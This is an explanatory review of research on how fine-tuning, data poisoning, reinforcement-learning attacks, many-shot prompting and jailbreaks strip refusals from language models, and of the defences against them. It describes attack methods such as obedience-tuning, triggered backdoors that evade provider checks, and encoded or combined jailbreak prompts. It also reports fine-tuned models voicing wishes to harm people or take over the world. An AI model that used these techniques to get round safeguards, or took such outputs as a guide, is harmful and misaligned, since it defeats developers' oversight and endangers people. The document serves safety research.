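*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 would still refuse harmful requests after further training. OpenAI had recently begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and anyone could download Llama 2's weights.

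The team trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied, going through the set five times. They then tested it on 330 other requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the top score:

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
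|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. For Llama 2, all ten examples fitted into one batch, so five passes through them updated the weights only five times. The test requests did not overlap with the training requests, so the models had stopped refusing in general rather than just repeating memorised answers. The team used the same system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) before and after training, so the prompt doesn't explain the increase.

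Another set of ten examples trained the models to put obedience to the user first, but contained no harmful requests or answers. After ten passes through the examples, 87.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the test requests received the top harmfulness score, up from 0% before the training. Llama 2 reached 72.1% after five passes. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes fairly shallow changes to a model. Later researchers tested this idea by examining models' internals.

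### Damage from harmless data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on public datasets that ordinary customers might use, going through each dataset once. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct consists of conversations about images. The table shows the share of answers with the top harmfulness score before and after this training:

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
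|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

Ten harmful examples did far more damage than thousands of harmless ones, so retraining alone can't explain the main result. The damage from harmless data is a separate worry because it can happen without anyone intending it. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a safe model into a chatbot for school pupils and assumes it will still refuse the same requests.

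Higher learning rates and smaller batches also generally made Llama 2 less safe when it was fine-tuned on Alpaca. In both models, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those where safety fell most. The team suggests that the original safety data may have covered these subjects less well, though the cause could also lie in pretraining.

### Who can retrain a model

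A stranger who posts text on the web can't carry out this attack, because it requires the ability to train the finished model.

Someone who holds a model's weights can choose the data, the training method and the number of attempts, and no company sees what they do. A customer of a fine-tuning service has much less control. In Qi's experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the customer could upload data and set the number of passes through it, but OpenAI ran the training and kept the weights. The training changed only the customer's private copy of the model. An attacker who fine-tunes a hosted model therefore gains a compliant assistant for their own use, but can't harm its other users this way.

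Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could also publish an adapter, a small set of added weights that other people can merge into their own copy of a model. This could weaken the safety of models whose users never intended that, but only if they choose to install the adapter.

### Mixed datasets and larger models

Qi's harmful examples made up the whole training set. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used mostly harmless datasets to test whether larger models are easier to corrupt. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, all of which had already been safety fine-tuned.

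Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which between 0 and 100 (0% to 2%) were harmful. One dataset mixed passages from books with harmful requests and compliant answers. Another mixed similar passages with hostile commentary about Joe Biden, to imitate a company that had chosen its news articles carelessly. The third was a version of Hubinger's code backdoor, with 2025 as the trigger year. Training made five passes through each dataset, and another model then scored the results from 0 to 1. For harmful requests, the score depended on whether the trained model refused and on how specific and convincing its answer was.

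They then estimated how much the rise in score depended on the logarithm of the model's size, while allowing for differences between model families and poison rates:

| Planted behaviour | Coefficient on log size | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Flawed code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

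If these are natural logarithms, the score for harmful requests would rise by about 0.15 more in a model ten times as large, and by about 0.24 more in a model with 72 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion. This is a moderate effect. The trend for the code backdoor is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

The scores may also overstate how much more easily larger models lose their refusals. A large model that complies will usually give a more specific and convincing answer than a small one, and so score higher even if both refuse equally often. Another possible explanation, from Bowen and colleagues, is that larger models learn more from each example, whatever it teaches. They suggest comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviours, which would show whether the effect of size is specific to harmful ones.

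The trend was reversed in one family, Google's Gemma 2, whose larger models were less affected than its smaller ones. For harmful requests and political bias, this pattern remained after a correction for having singled out the family after seeing the results. The team notes that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable, so the larger ones may not be especially robust. In separate tests of attacks on fine-tuning, Li and colleagues found that effectiveness depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Larger models may be somewhat more vulnerable on average, but a developer can't tell from a model's size whether it is safe to fine-tune.

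The lowest nonzero poison rate that Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5%, or 25 examples. They expect future models to be vulnerable at rates well below that, but this is an extrapolation. Within the range they tested, an exploratory analysis found no clear sign that the effect of model size changed with the poison rate.

### What provider checks changed

Qi and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI before publication. By the time of Bowen's experiments, OpenAI had checks on both the uploaded data and the finished model. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the mixture with harmful answers, OpenAI's system detected the harmful behaviour and disabled the resulting models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had no check on the finished model, and both learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour from the same data.

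Other behaviours were harder to catch. OpenAI's system blocked GPT-4o mini after it learned the political bias. It didn't block GPT-4o, which reached a nearly maximal bias score, as did GPT-4. Most of the GPT models didn't learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned a moderate version of it when 2% of the data was poisoned.

Bowen and colleagues eventually obtained a version of GPT-4o that refused only 4% of harmful test requests, so the checks at the time made an attack harder but didn't prevent it. They also report that jailbreak-tuning, which includes a jailbreak in the harmful training examples, can raise measured vulnerability by more than 60 percentage points over ordinary poisoned data. The number of harmful examples therefore doesn't predict the damage well unless we also know how the attacker wrote them. All these GPT models are now old, so we can't infer from these results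 how well any current fine-tuning service would resist an attack.

### One prompt and many answers

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft removed refusals without writing any harmful answers themselves. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that developers commonly use to improve models. The attacker supplies a prompt, the model being attacked writes eight answers, and a second model scores them, giving high scores to answers that carry out a harmful request. An answer's advantage is (*r* − μ)/σ, where *r* is its score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all eight scores. Training favours answers with a positive advantage.

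Researchers retrained 15 open models, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, on a single prompt. It asked for a piece of misinformation, which is fairly mild compared with most of what these models refuse. On a test of 44 kinds of harmful request, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, went from complying 13% of the time to 93%. The increase covered violence, crime and other subjects unrelated to the training prompt. On another test, StrongREJECT, the same model's attack success rate rose only from 0% to 46%. Since that test takes account of how useful an answer is, the model may often have complied without giving much help.

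The models' ordinary abilities typically stayed within a few percent of their original level, partly because the training penalized drifting far from the original model. To compare methods, the team multiplied the attack success rate by the share of ordinary ability that survived. Training on the one prompt scored 79% on average, compared with 81% for training on a larger set of harmful requests and 69% for abliteration, an older method that edits the weights directly to suppress refusals.

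The attacker has to write only a single prompt, but the model gets much more information than that. It produces many answers to the prompt, typically over one to ten passes, and learns from the judge's score for each group of answers. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had already learned in detail what makes an answer harmful. Qi's experiment with ten examples needed no judge. Which experiment is more data-efficient depends on whether we count prompts, answers or scores.

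The attacker also needs control over the training method, which anyone who holds the weights has. Russinovich and colleagues adjusted the settings for each family of models, so the method takes some skill. In its account of the research, Microsoft (2026) stresses that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful output in many deployments. This is compatible with the results because most users can't retrain the model.

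### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse in ways that have little to do with refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. Its answers to questions on unrelated subjects then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. The team used the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of flawed examples.

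Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team got its headline rate of about 20% misaligned answers on eight questions, which the team had chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better guide to how often the model misbehaved in general.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such a model may still refuse a direct harmful request while giving worse answers to open questions about power, harm or society. A standard test of refusals could therefore miss the problem. Qi's results are much stronger evidence than emergent misalignment that a little data can make a model useful for causing harm.

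Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the effect in GPT-4o and in 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on a single pass through 5,400 examples of insecure code, and a second copy on secure code as a control. They asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences, one of which began with a person whose trust had been betrayed. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, and the copy trained on insecure code described an armed revenge. They used another model to score each completion for alignment from 0 to 10.

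GPT-4o reproduced the original result. Among the open models, only two had a statistically significant gap between the two copies in both of the runs that the team did for each model:

| Model | Parameters | Gap in first run | Gap in second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
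| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The "2 out of 12" result makes the boundary look sharper than it is. Llama's gap was almost as large as Qwen3-235B's in its first run and larger in its second. Still, the effect is clearly far from universal with insecure code. It was also stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and average gap. That correlation depends mostly on a few models above 200 billion parameters, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate.

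The amount of training mattered as well. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned on other subjects. In its first run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight updates, or about 1,000 examples, and showed no significant misalignment. Across the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept an average of 93% of the task. A checkpoint counted as safe if its misalignment didn't differ significantly from the control's, so a small difference could have gone undetected. OpenAI's service doesn't let customers stop training part-way, so for GPT-4o the team cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task.

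Ten harmful examples were enough to remove refusals, whereas code took hundreds or thousands of examples to cause emergent misalignment. But the type of flaw in the training data matters a great deal. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly misaligned, and stopping training early could not prevent this without giving up much of the performance on the task. Some of the test sentences were about safety and harm, which reckless medical advice also involves, so the models were partly behaving badly on the subject of their training. Seven of the 12 models also got worse on a test of general truthfulness, which is further from that subject.

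This helps explain why the replications got different results. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes earlier work that found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In one case, training a single very small adapter was enough. Those datasets are openly harmful, like the medical data that affected every model Schreiber and Goldstein tried, whereas insecure code looks harmful only to a programmer who notices the flaw.

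The bad behaviour also varies across subjects and test questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activations on a question before the narrow training can help predict how badly it will answer afterwards. The choice of questions can therefore change the measured rate a lot, even when nobody chose them to influence it.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow fine-tuning also produced misalignment, and a few good examples then seemed to remove it almost at once. The paper traces most of this quick recovery to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A study that hadn't checked for length would have concluded that a few good examples reliably cure misalignment.

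### Old bird names

The narrow data doesn't need to contain anything bad. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* fine-tuned a model on 208 archaic names for birds, and the model took on a nineteenth-century outlook on unrelated subjects. It behaved as if every conversation were taking place in the past, which would be a simple explanation for the old names. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) raises the worry that an attacker could use data like this to install a harmful persona without any single example looking suspicious.

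In Clarke and colleagues' experiments with obsolete bird names, adding modern names made the model's old-fashioned outlook much stronger under a trigger. This suggests that the effect is real and that an attacker could confine it to chosen prompts. But having an old-fashioned outlook is different from complying with harmful requests, so the experiments don't show that 208 harmless examples can remove a model's refusals.

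### Defences for services and for open weights

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can add its own safety data to whatever the customer uploads. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo by mixing in harmful requests paired with refusals:

| Customer's data | Refusals added | Most harmful answers, without refusals added | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 100 | 91.8% | 23.0% |
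| 10 obedience examples | 10 | 87.3% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 31.8% | 22.1% |

Safety improved greatly in the first two cases, but no mixture restored it to its original level. With Alpaca, mixing in 250 refusals worked about as well as mixing in 1,000.

A company can also test the fine-tuned model before the customer gets to use it, but this works less well if the customer plants a backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger and 100 refusals that didn't. The fine-tuned model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of requests without the trigger, not far above the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% of requests with it.

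None of this restrains someone who has downloaded the weights. For open models, developers have tried tamper-resistant training, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during development and adjusts the weights so that an attack makes little progress. Later tests broke such defences by changing ordinary settings of the attacker's training run. A defence that holds only against the attacks its developers simulated is of little use, because the attacker chooses the method and can keep trying. Li and colleagues' experiments point to a similar weakness across the field. Defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, and success also depended on the model's architecture and on whether it had safety training beforehand.

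### Restoring willingness and restoring knowledge

Qi's ten examples could not have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo how to answer 330 different harmful requests. The fine-tuning only got the model to use what it had already learned in pretraining, as did training on Tan's one-word answers and on the single misinformation prompt.

So a developer who wants an open model to resist retraining could leave dangerous knowledge out of its pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out dangerous biological knowledge and then measuring how much retraining restored it. The filtered models resisted much longer retraining than models with defences added after pretraining. An attacker can use a handful of examples to make a filtered model willing to answer, but to restore the knowledge they have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes far more data.

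Russinovich and colleagues saw a similar effect when they retrained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 200 sexual prompts. Harmful output on other sexual prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90%. Unlike in the language models, the effect on violent and disturbing prompts was smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that the generator may never have learned some of these images well, so undoing the safety tuning wasn't enough to produce them. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it.

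A test that only counts refusals would miss the benefit of filtering, since a model that complies but has no useful knowledge still fails it. Filtering protects only against harms that need specialised knowledge. Harassment, ordinary fraud and fake news mostly need general writing ability, which no developer would remove. A model that can search the web might also look up some of what the filter removed.

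## Jailbreaks observed in deployed models

A jailbreak adds no training data, so it is useful as evidence here mainly because it can point to gaps in the safety data. If a model refuses a request in English but answers the same request written in an obscure code, a natural guess is that nobody trained it to refuse requests in that code. That guess needs testing, because a jailbreak can also work for reasons that have little to do with such gaps.

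### Two explanations from 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations that researchers still use.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Suppose a user makes a harmful request and tells the model to begin its answer by cheerfully agreeing. Instruction training rewards the model for following this harmless-looking instruction. Once the model has agreed, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation in its pretraining text, so it answers the request.

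Wei and colleagues argue that RLHF has this conflict built in. They point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited. Its training maximised, roughly,

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) + *γ* · E[log *π*(*z*)]

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, *π* is the model in training, *π*₀ is the model it started from, and *z* is ordinary pretraining text. The second term penalises the model for moving away from *π*₀, and the third rewards it for continuing to predict pretraining text well. More safety data changes what the first term rewards but does not remove the other two.

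The second explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model learns codes, languages and formats that the safety examples don't include. It can follow instructions in them without having learned to refuse harmful requests made in them. Only this explanation is directly about training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) develops it by classifying jailbreaks according to the domains of language that a model's training covered.

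Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on leading models of early 2023, using 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' safety testing. They labelled the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if the answer was on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

| What the prompt did | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 3% | 0% |
| Demanded an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
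| Demanded a neutral opening | 6% | 0% |
| Ruled out the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Reversed those rules | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded both the request and the answer | 34% | 38% |
| Combined several techniques | 94% | 81% |
| Any of 28 attacks, for each request | 100% | 100% |

The neutral opening and the reversed rules are controls for whether the specific wording matters, rather than just the presence of extra instructions. With only 32 requests, 22% against 6% is seven successes against two, which is only suggestive. The result for the refusal rules, eight successes against none, is stronger evidence. The combined attack also worked on a second set of 317 requests that the team had not looked at while designing the attack, with success rates of 93% and 87%.

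The encoded requests are the best evidence for mismatched generalization. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models tested, mostly couldn't read the code and gave harmful answers to 3% of the encoded requests. GPT-4 had learned to read it, presumably in pretraining, but its safety training didn't cover this ability, so encoded requests could be used to attack it.

Anthropic apparently closed one gap in Claude v1.3, which resisted every role-play attack but still complied with encoded requests. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. But it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, so it may have learned to recognise the format instead of the harm.

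This evidence is indirect, as Wei and colleagues say, because neither company published its training data. A direct test would be to remove one type of example from the safety fine-tuning data, retrain the model and check which jailbreaks start to work. Open datasets such as Olmo 3's make this possible, although jailbreak texts posted online can also end up in pretraining data and make the result harder to interpret.

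*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines attacks to test the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in the safety data. The high success rates of combined attacks in 2023 fit this hypothesis. But a combination can also put more pressure on the model to follow instructions, so its success doesn't by itself favour gaps in the safety data over competing objectives as the explanation.

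### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

One kind of jailbreak works much like training, because language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning). *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) describes an attack that fills a single prompt with up to hundreds of examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, followed by the attacker's request. The attack had only recently become practical, because earlier models couldn't take in such long prompts.

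Models that had refused began to comply when given enough examples. Anil and colleagues got Claude 2.0 to insult users and give instructions for building weapons, and they measured similar trends in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Those models are old, and their success rates aren't evidence about current ones, but how the success rate changed with the number of examples is of more lasting interest.

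Let *p*(*n*) be the probability of the harmful response after *n* examples. The team found that the quantity −log *p*(*n*), which is large when the response is unlikely, falls roughly as a power law:

−log *p*(*n*) ≈ *C* · *n*^(−*α*)

*C* sets how unlikely the response is at first, and *α* sets how quickly examples make it more likely. Each doubling of the number of examples, *n*, divides the quantity by 2^*α*. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, harmless tasks follow the same kind of law. The model seems to learn the harmful pattern the same way it would learn to answer trivia questions from examples.

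Safety fine-tuning against the attack helped, but only by making the attack longer. Schaeffer, one of the paper's authors, reports that it raised the number of examples needed but kept the same scaling law, which in the formula means a larger *C* with the same *α*. If training multiplies *C* by *m*, the attacker needs *m*^(1/*α*) times as many examples to reach the same probability. For illustration, if *α* were one half, doubling *C* would force the attacker to write four times as many. This is a real obstacle when the prompt has a length limit, but it weakens each time developers raise that limit.

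Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, and here a few hundred examples in a prompt had a similar effect on other models. There may even be a formal connection between rare training data and the length of prompt needed to bring out a behaviour. But examples in a prompt only affect the conversation they appear in, so the attacker has to supply them again each time, and the model doesn't change for other users.

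### What testers find now

Most current tests look for a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023 and has stress-tested safeguards with the companies that built them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

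Jailbreaks had become harder to find, at least in some areas. The report compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. This roughly 40-fold increase comes from one pair of systems in the most heavily defended subject, so it isn't an estimate of how quickly safeguards improve in general. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the Institute, reports that jailbreaking a single model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

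FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested newer models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreak techniques down into 67 components and recombined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

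| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs apply to an attacker who already has the team's toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, notes that some components came from public forums and code repositories and would take about fifteen minutes to find. The team also tested two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in those either.

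Finding no working attack in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the random attacks were a fair sample, some 300,000 could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out dynamic attacks, which repeatedly adjust the prompt in response to the target, whereas the Institute's experts could spend hours developing an attack for one system. That may explain why the experts always succeeded while FAR.AI's fixed attacks did not, though the two groups also tested different models.

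A newer model can resist jailbreaks better in one subject without improving in others. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, they produced about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap probably comes from how OpenAI chooses its attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that automated attackers wrote the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests to break earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Even at Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who tried ten such prompts would get at least one past the model's refusals about 59% of the time, if the prompts succeeded or failed independently.

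The system card includes a harder test for this reason. Automated attackers talk with the model and adapt to its answers. They get a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too.

Failure rates can look much higher when a single bad answer is enough to fail a model. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the London group Tech against Terrorism put 627 requests to each of 134 models. Complete answers came from 81 models and useful advice from another 51, and only two models passed. Yet a user who claimed to be a terrorist got a usable response in just under 2% of cases. That low rate is compatible with nearly every model failing if one bad answer was enough to fail, as the newspaper's account suggests.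 A model with a 1% chance of answering each request would have a 99.8% chance of answering at least one of 627.

In the same survey, a user who claimed to be a safety researcher got a usable response in 16.9% of cases, nearly nine times as often. Competing objectives would predict this, since a respectable purpose strengthens the case for being helpful. The result is only partly a failure, because real safety researchers do ask such questions and a developer may have wanted the model to consider the stated purpose, although the model can't verify it.

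None of these measures captures how much an attacker gains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating scale meant to do so. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale gives the most weight to whether a jailbreak lets an attacker do more than they already could with other tools. The Forum is still taking comments and advises against relying on the scale yet.

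### Refusals in the weights and classifiers around them

A deployed chatbot usually consists of more than one model. Developers add classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, that read the user's message, the answer or the main model's activations and can block the exchange. These classifiers are separate from the main model's weights, so someone who copied the weights would not get them. A test of the whole product therefore can't measure how well safety fine-tuning alone worked.

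OpenAI separates a model's safety training from the classifiers around it more clearly than most developers do. The jailbreak tests in its Astra system card use the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in production. The results are therefore better evidence about the training than tests through the public product would be, but worse evidence about what an attacker would face.

GPT-5.6 Sol allows a rough comparison between a model's own refusals and the full deployed system. The model's refusals held against only 59% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the deployed system, for cyber requests or anything else. The difference doesn't measure how much protection the surrounding system adds, because the two sets of attacks were different and a universal jailbreak is much harder to achieve than a single success. But it is consistent with OpenAI's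 account of its priorities. OpenAI says it concentrated on the surrounding system for GPT-5.6, including new classifiers that read activations, and invested further in the model's own refusals for Astra.

The UK Institute's results are harder to attribute to any one safeguard because companies introduced several around the same time. The Institute credits the recent progress to new methods of safety training, real-time monitors such as Constitutional Classifiers, and quicker repair of known jailbreaks. These measures made attacks harder, but testers still found a universal jailbreak in the system that took them over 7 hours to break.

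The difference between subjects suggests that a separate monitor, rather than safety training, may be blocking the biological requests. The Institute points out that a monitor may cover only one category of request. A gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes within the same model would be surprising if safety training had made the model resistant to jailbreaks in general, but much less surprising if a special monitor guards the biological requests. This evidence isn't decisive, because the company may also have concentrated its safety training on biology, which would leave a similar gap.

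Users of open-weight models can switch off the classifiers. Davies estimates that these models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Users can also fine-tune away the refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the classifiers.

A classifier blocks more jailbreaks when it and the model fail on different inputs. Suppose a model answers 10% of jailbreak attempts and a classifier misses 10% of harmful answers. If the failures are independent, 1% of attempts succeed. If the same prompts fool both, as many as 10% could. The Institute gives the example of an attacker who uses a language or encoding that the model understands but a weaker monitor doesn't. Wei and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2023 and argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

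A developer can make a classifier stricter, but it will then block more legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some ordinary tasks at launch, including some not directly related to cybersecurity.

### Shallow training or a general weakness

People draw two different lessons from jailbreaks. One is that alignment training is shallow, teaching a model to refuse requests that resemble those in its safety data but leaving everything else mostly unchanged. The other is that neural networks in general are easy to fool. For example, an image classifier can mistake a panda for another animal after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Developers train these classifiers from the start on the task they fail at, with no separate safety stage, so a shortage of safety data can't explain the failure.

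If jailbreaks come from shallow training, broader and better safety data, perhaps starting in pretraining, should fix most of them. But if they are analogous to adversarial images, more data may only move the weak points elsewhere.

Wei and colleagues saw important differences between jailbreaks and the altered images that fool classifiers. The images cause errors, whereas a jailbreak brings out an ability the model has. Jailbreaks also tend to be readable by people and to work across many requests, unlike many earlier image attacks.

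The first of these differences is less clear than it seems. Deciding whether to refuse is a kind of classification, and a model that answers a harmful request has misclassified it, however good the answer is. Known jailbreaks may also be readable because of how people look for them. Automated methods such as GCG use a model's internals to search for a prompt that works, which is much closer to how researchers construct adversarial images. FAR.AI excluded those methods from its tests, so a model that does well on its leaderboard resists familiar tricks but could still be vulnerable to this kind of search.

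Attacks absent from a model's training give a better test. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training data. The attackers in its conversation test were also new to Astra and quite different from those used in training. Astra still refused at high rates in the fixed tests and improved on earlier models in the conversation test. This favours the view that gaps in training cause many jailbreaks, because better training also helped against attacks it did not cover. But the tests are OpenAI's own, and adversarial training also makes image classifiers more robust without making them hard to fool in general.

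Classifier failures are some evidence against explaining jailbreaks by the conflict between helpfulness and safety alone. Developers train a jailbreak detector only to detect misuse, so that conflict can't explain why it misses an attack, though it might explain why a chatbot fails. If attackers can find inputs that evade detectors, some of the problem probably lies in neural networks themselves, although gaps in the detector's training data could produce the same result.

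Greater general ability has not made models reliably resistant to jailbreaks either. In data from a public competition, the UK Institute found that a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The Institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Both views are consistent with the weak correlation, since a more capable model has more abilities for the safety training to cover and is still a neural network.

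The two views also explain somewhat different facts. A general weakness of neural networks would explain why experts keep finding some input that works, even in the best-defended systems. It wouldn't explain why finding one costs $58 for one company's model and more than $14,000 for another's, since both are large neural networks. Differences in training and in the surrounding classifiers more likely explain that gap. If a jailbreak is cheap and readable and stops working after the developer adds the right examples, it is fair to blame the safety data. The mere fact that someone eventually broke a system is poor evidence that its training was shallow.

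## Studies of what safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Jailbreak tests record only a model's answers, so they are a poor way to tell whether its safety training was shallow. Researchers who have the model's weights can check more directly by comparing the model before and after safety training, and by altering its internal computations to see which changes stop it from refusing. Much of this work uses Llama 2, because Meta published it both with and without safety training.

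### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-tuned models with their base models, the versions that come straight out of pretraining. (Qi also led the 2023 experiments with ten harmful examples.) They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in an answer, they gave both models the same text so far and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

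*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) · log[*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

Here *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the safety-tuned model and the base model give to token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *D* is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

In both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the safety-tuned model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, when the two models predicted much the same continuation.

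A change to the first tokens can change the whole answer because each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is

*P*(*h* | *x*) = *P*(*h*₁ | *x*) × *P*(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

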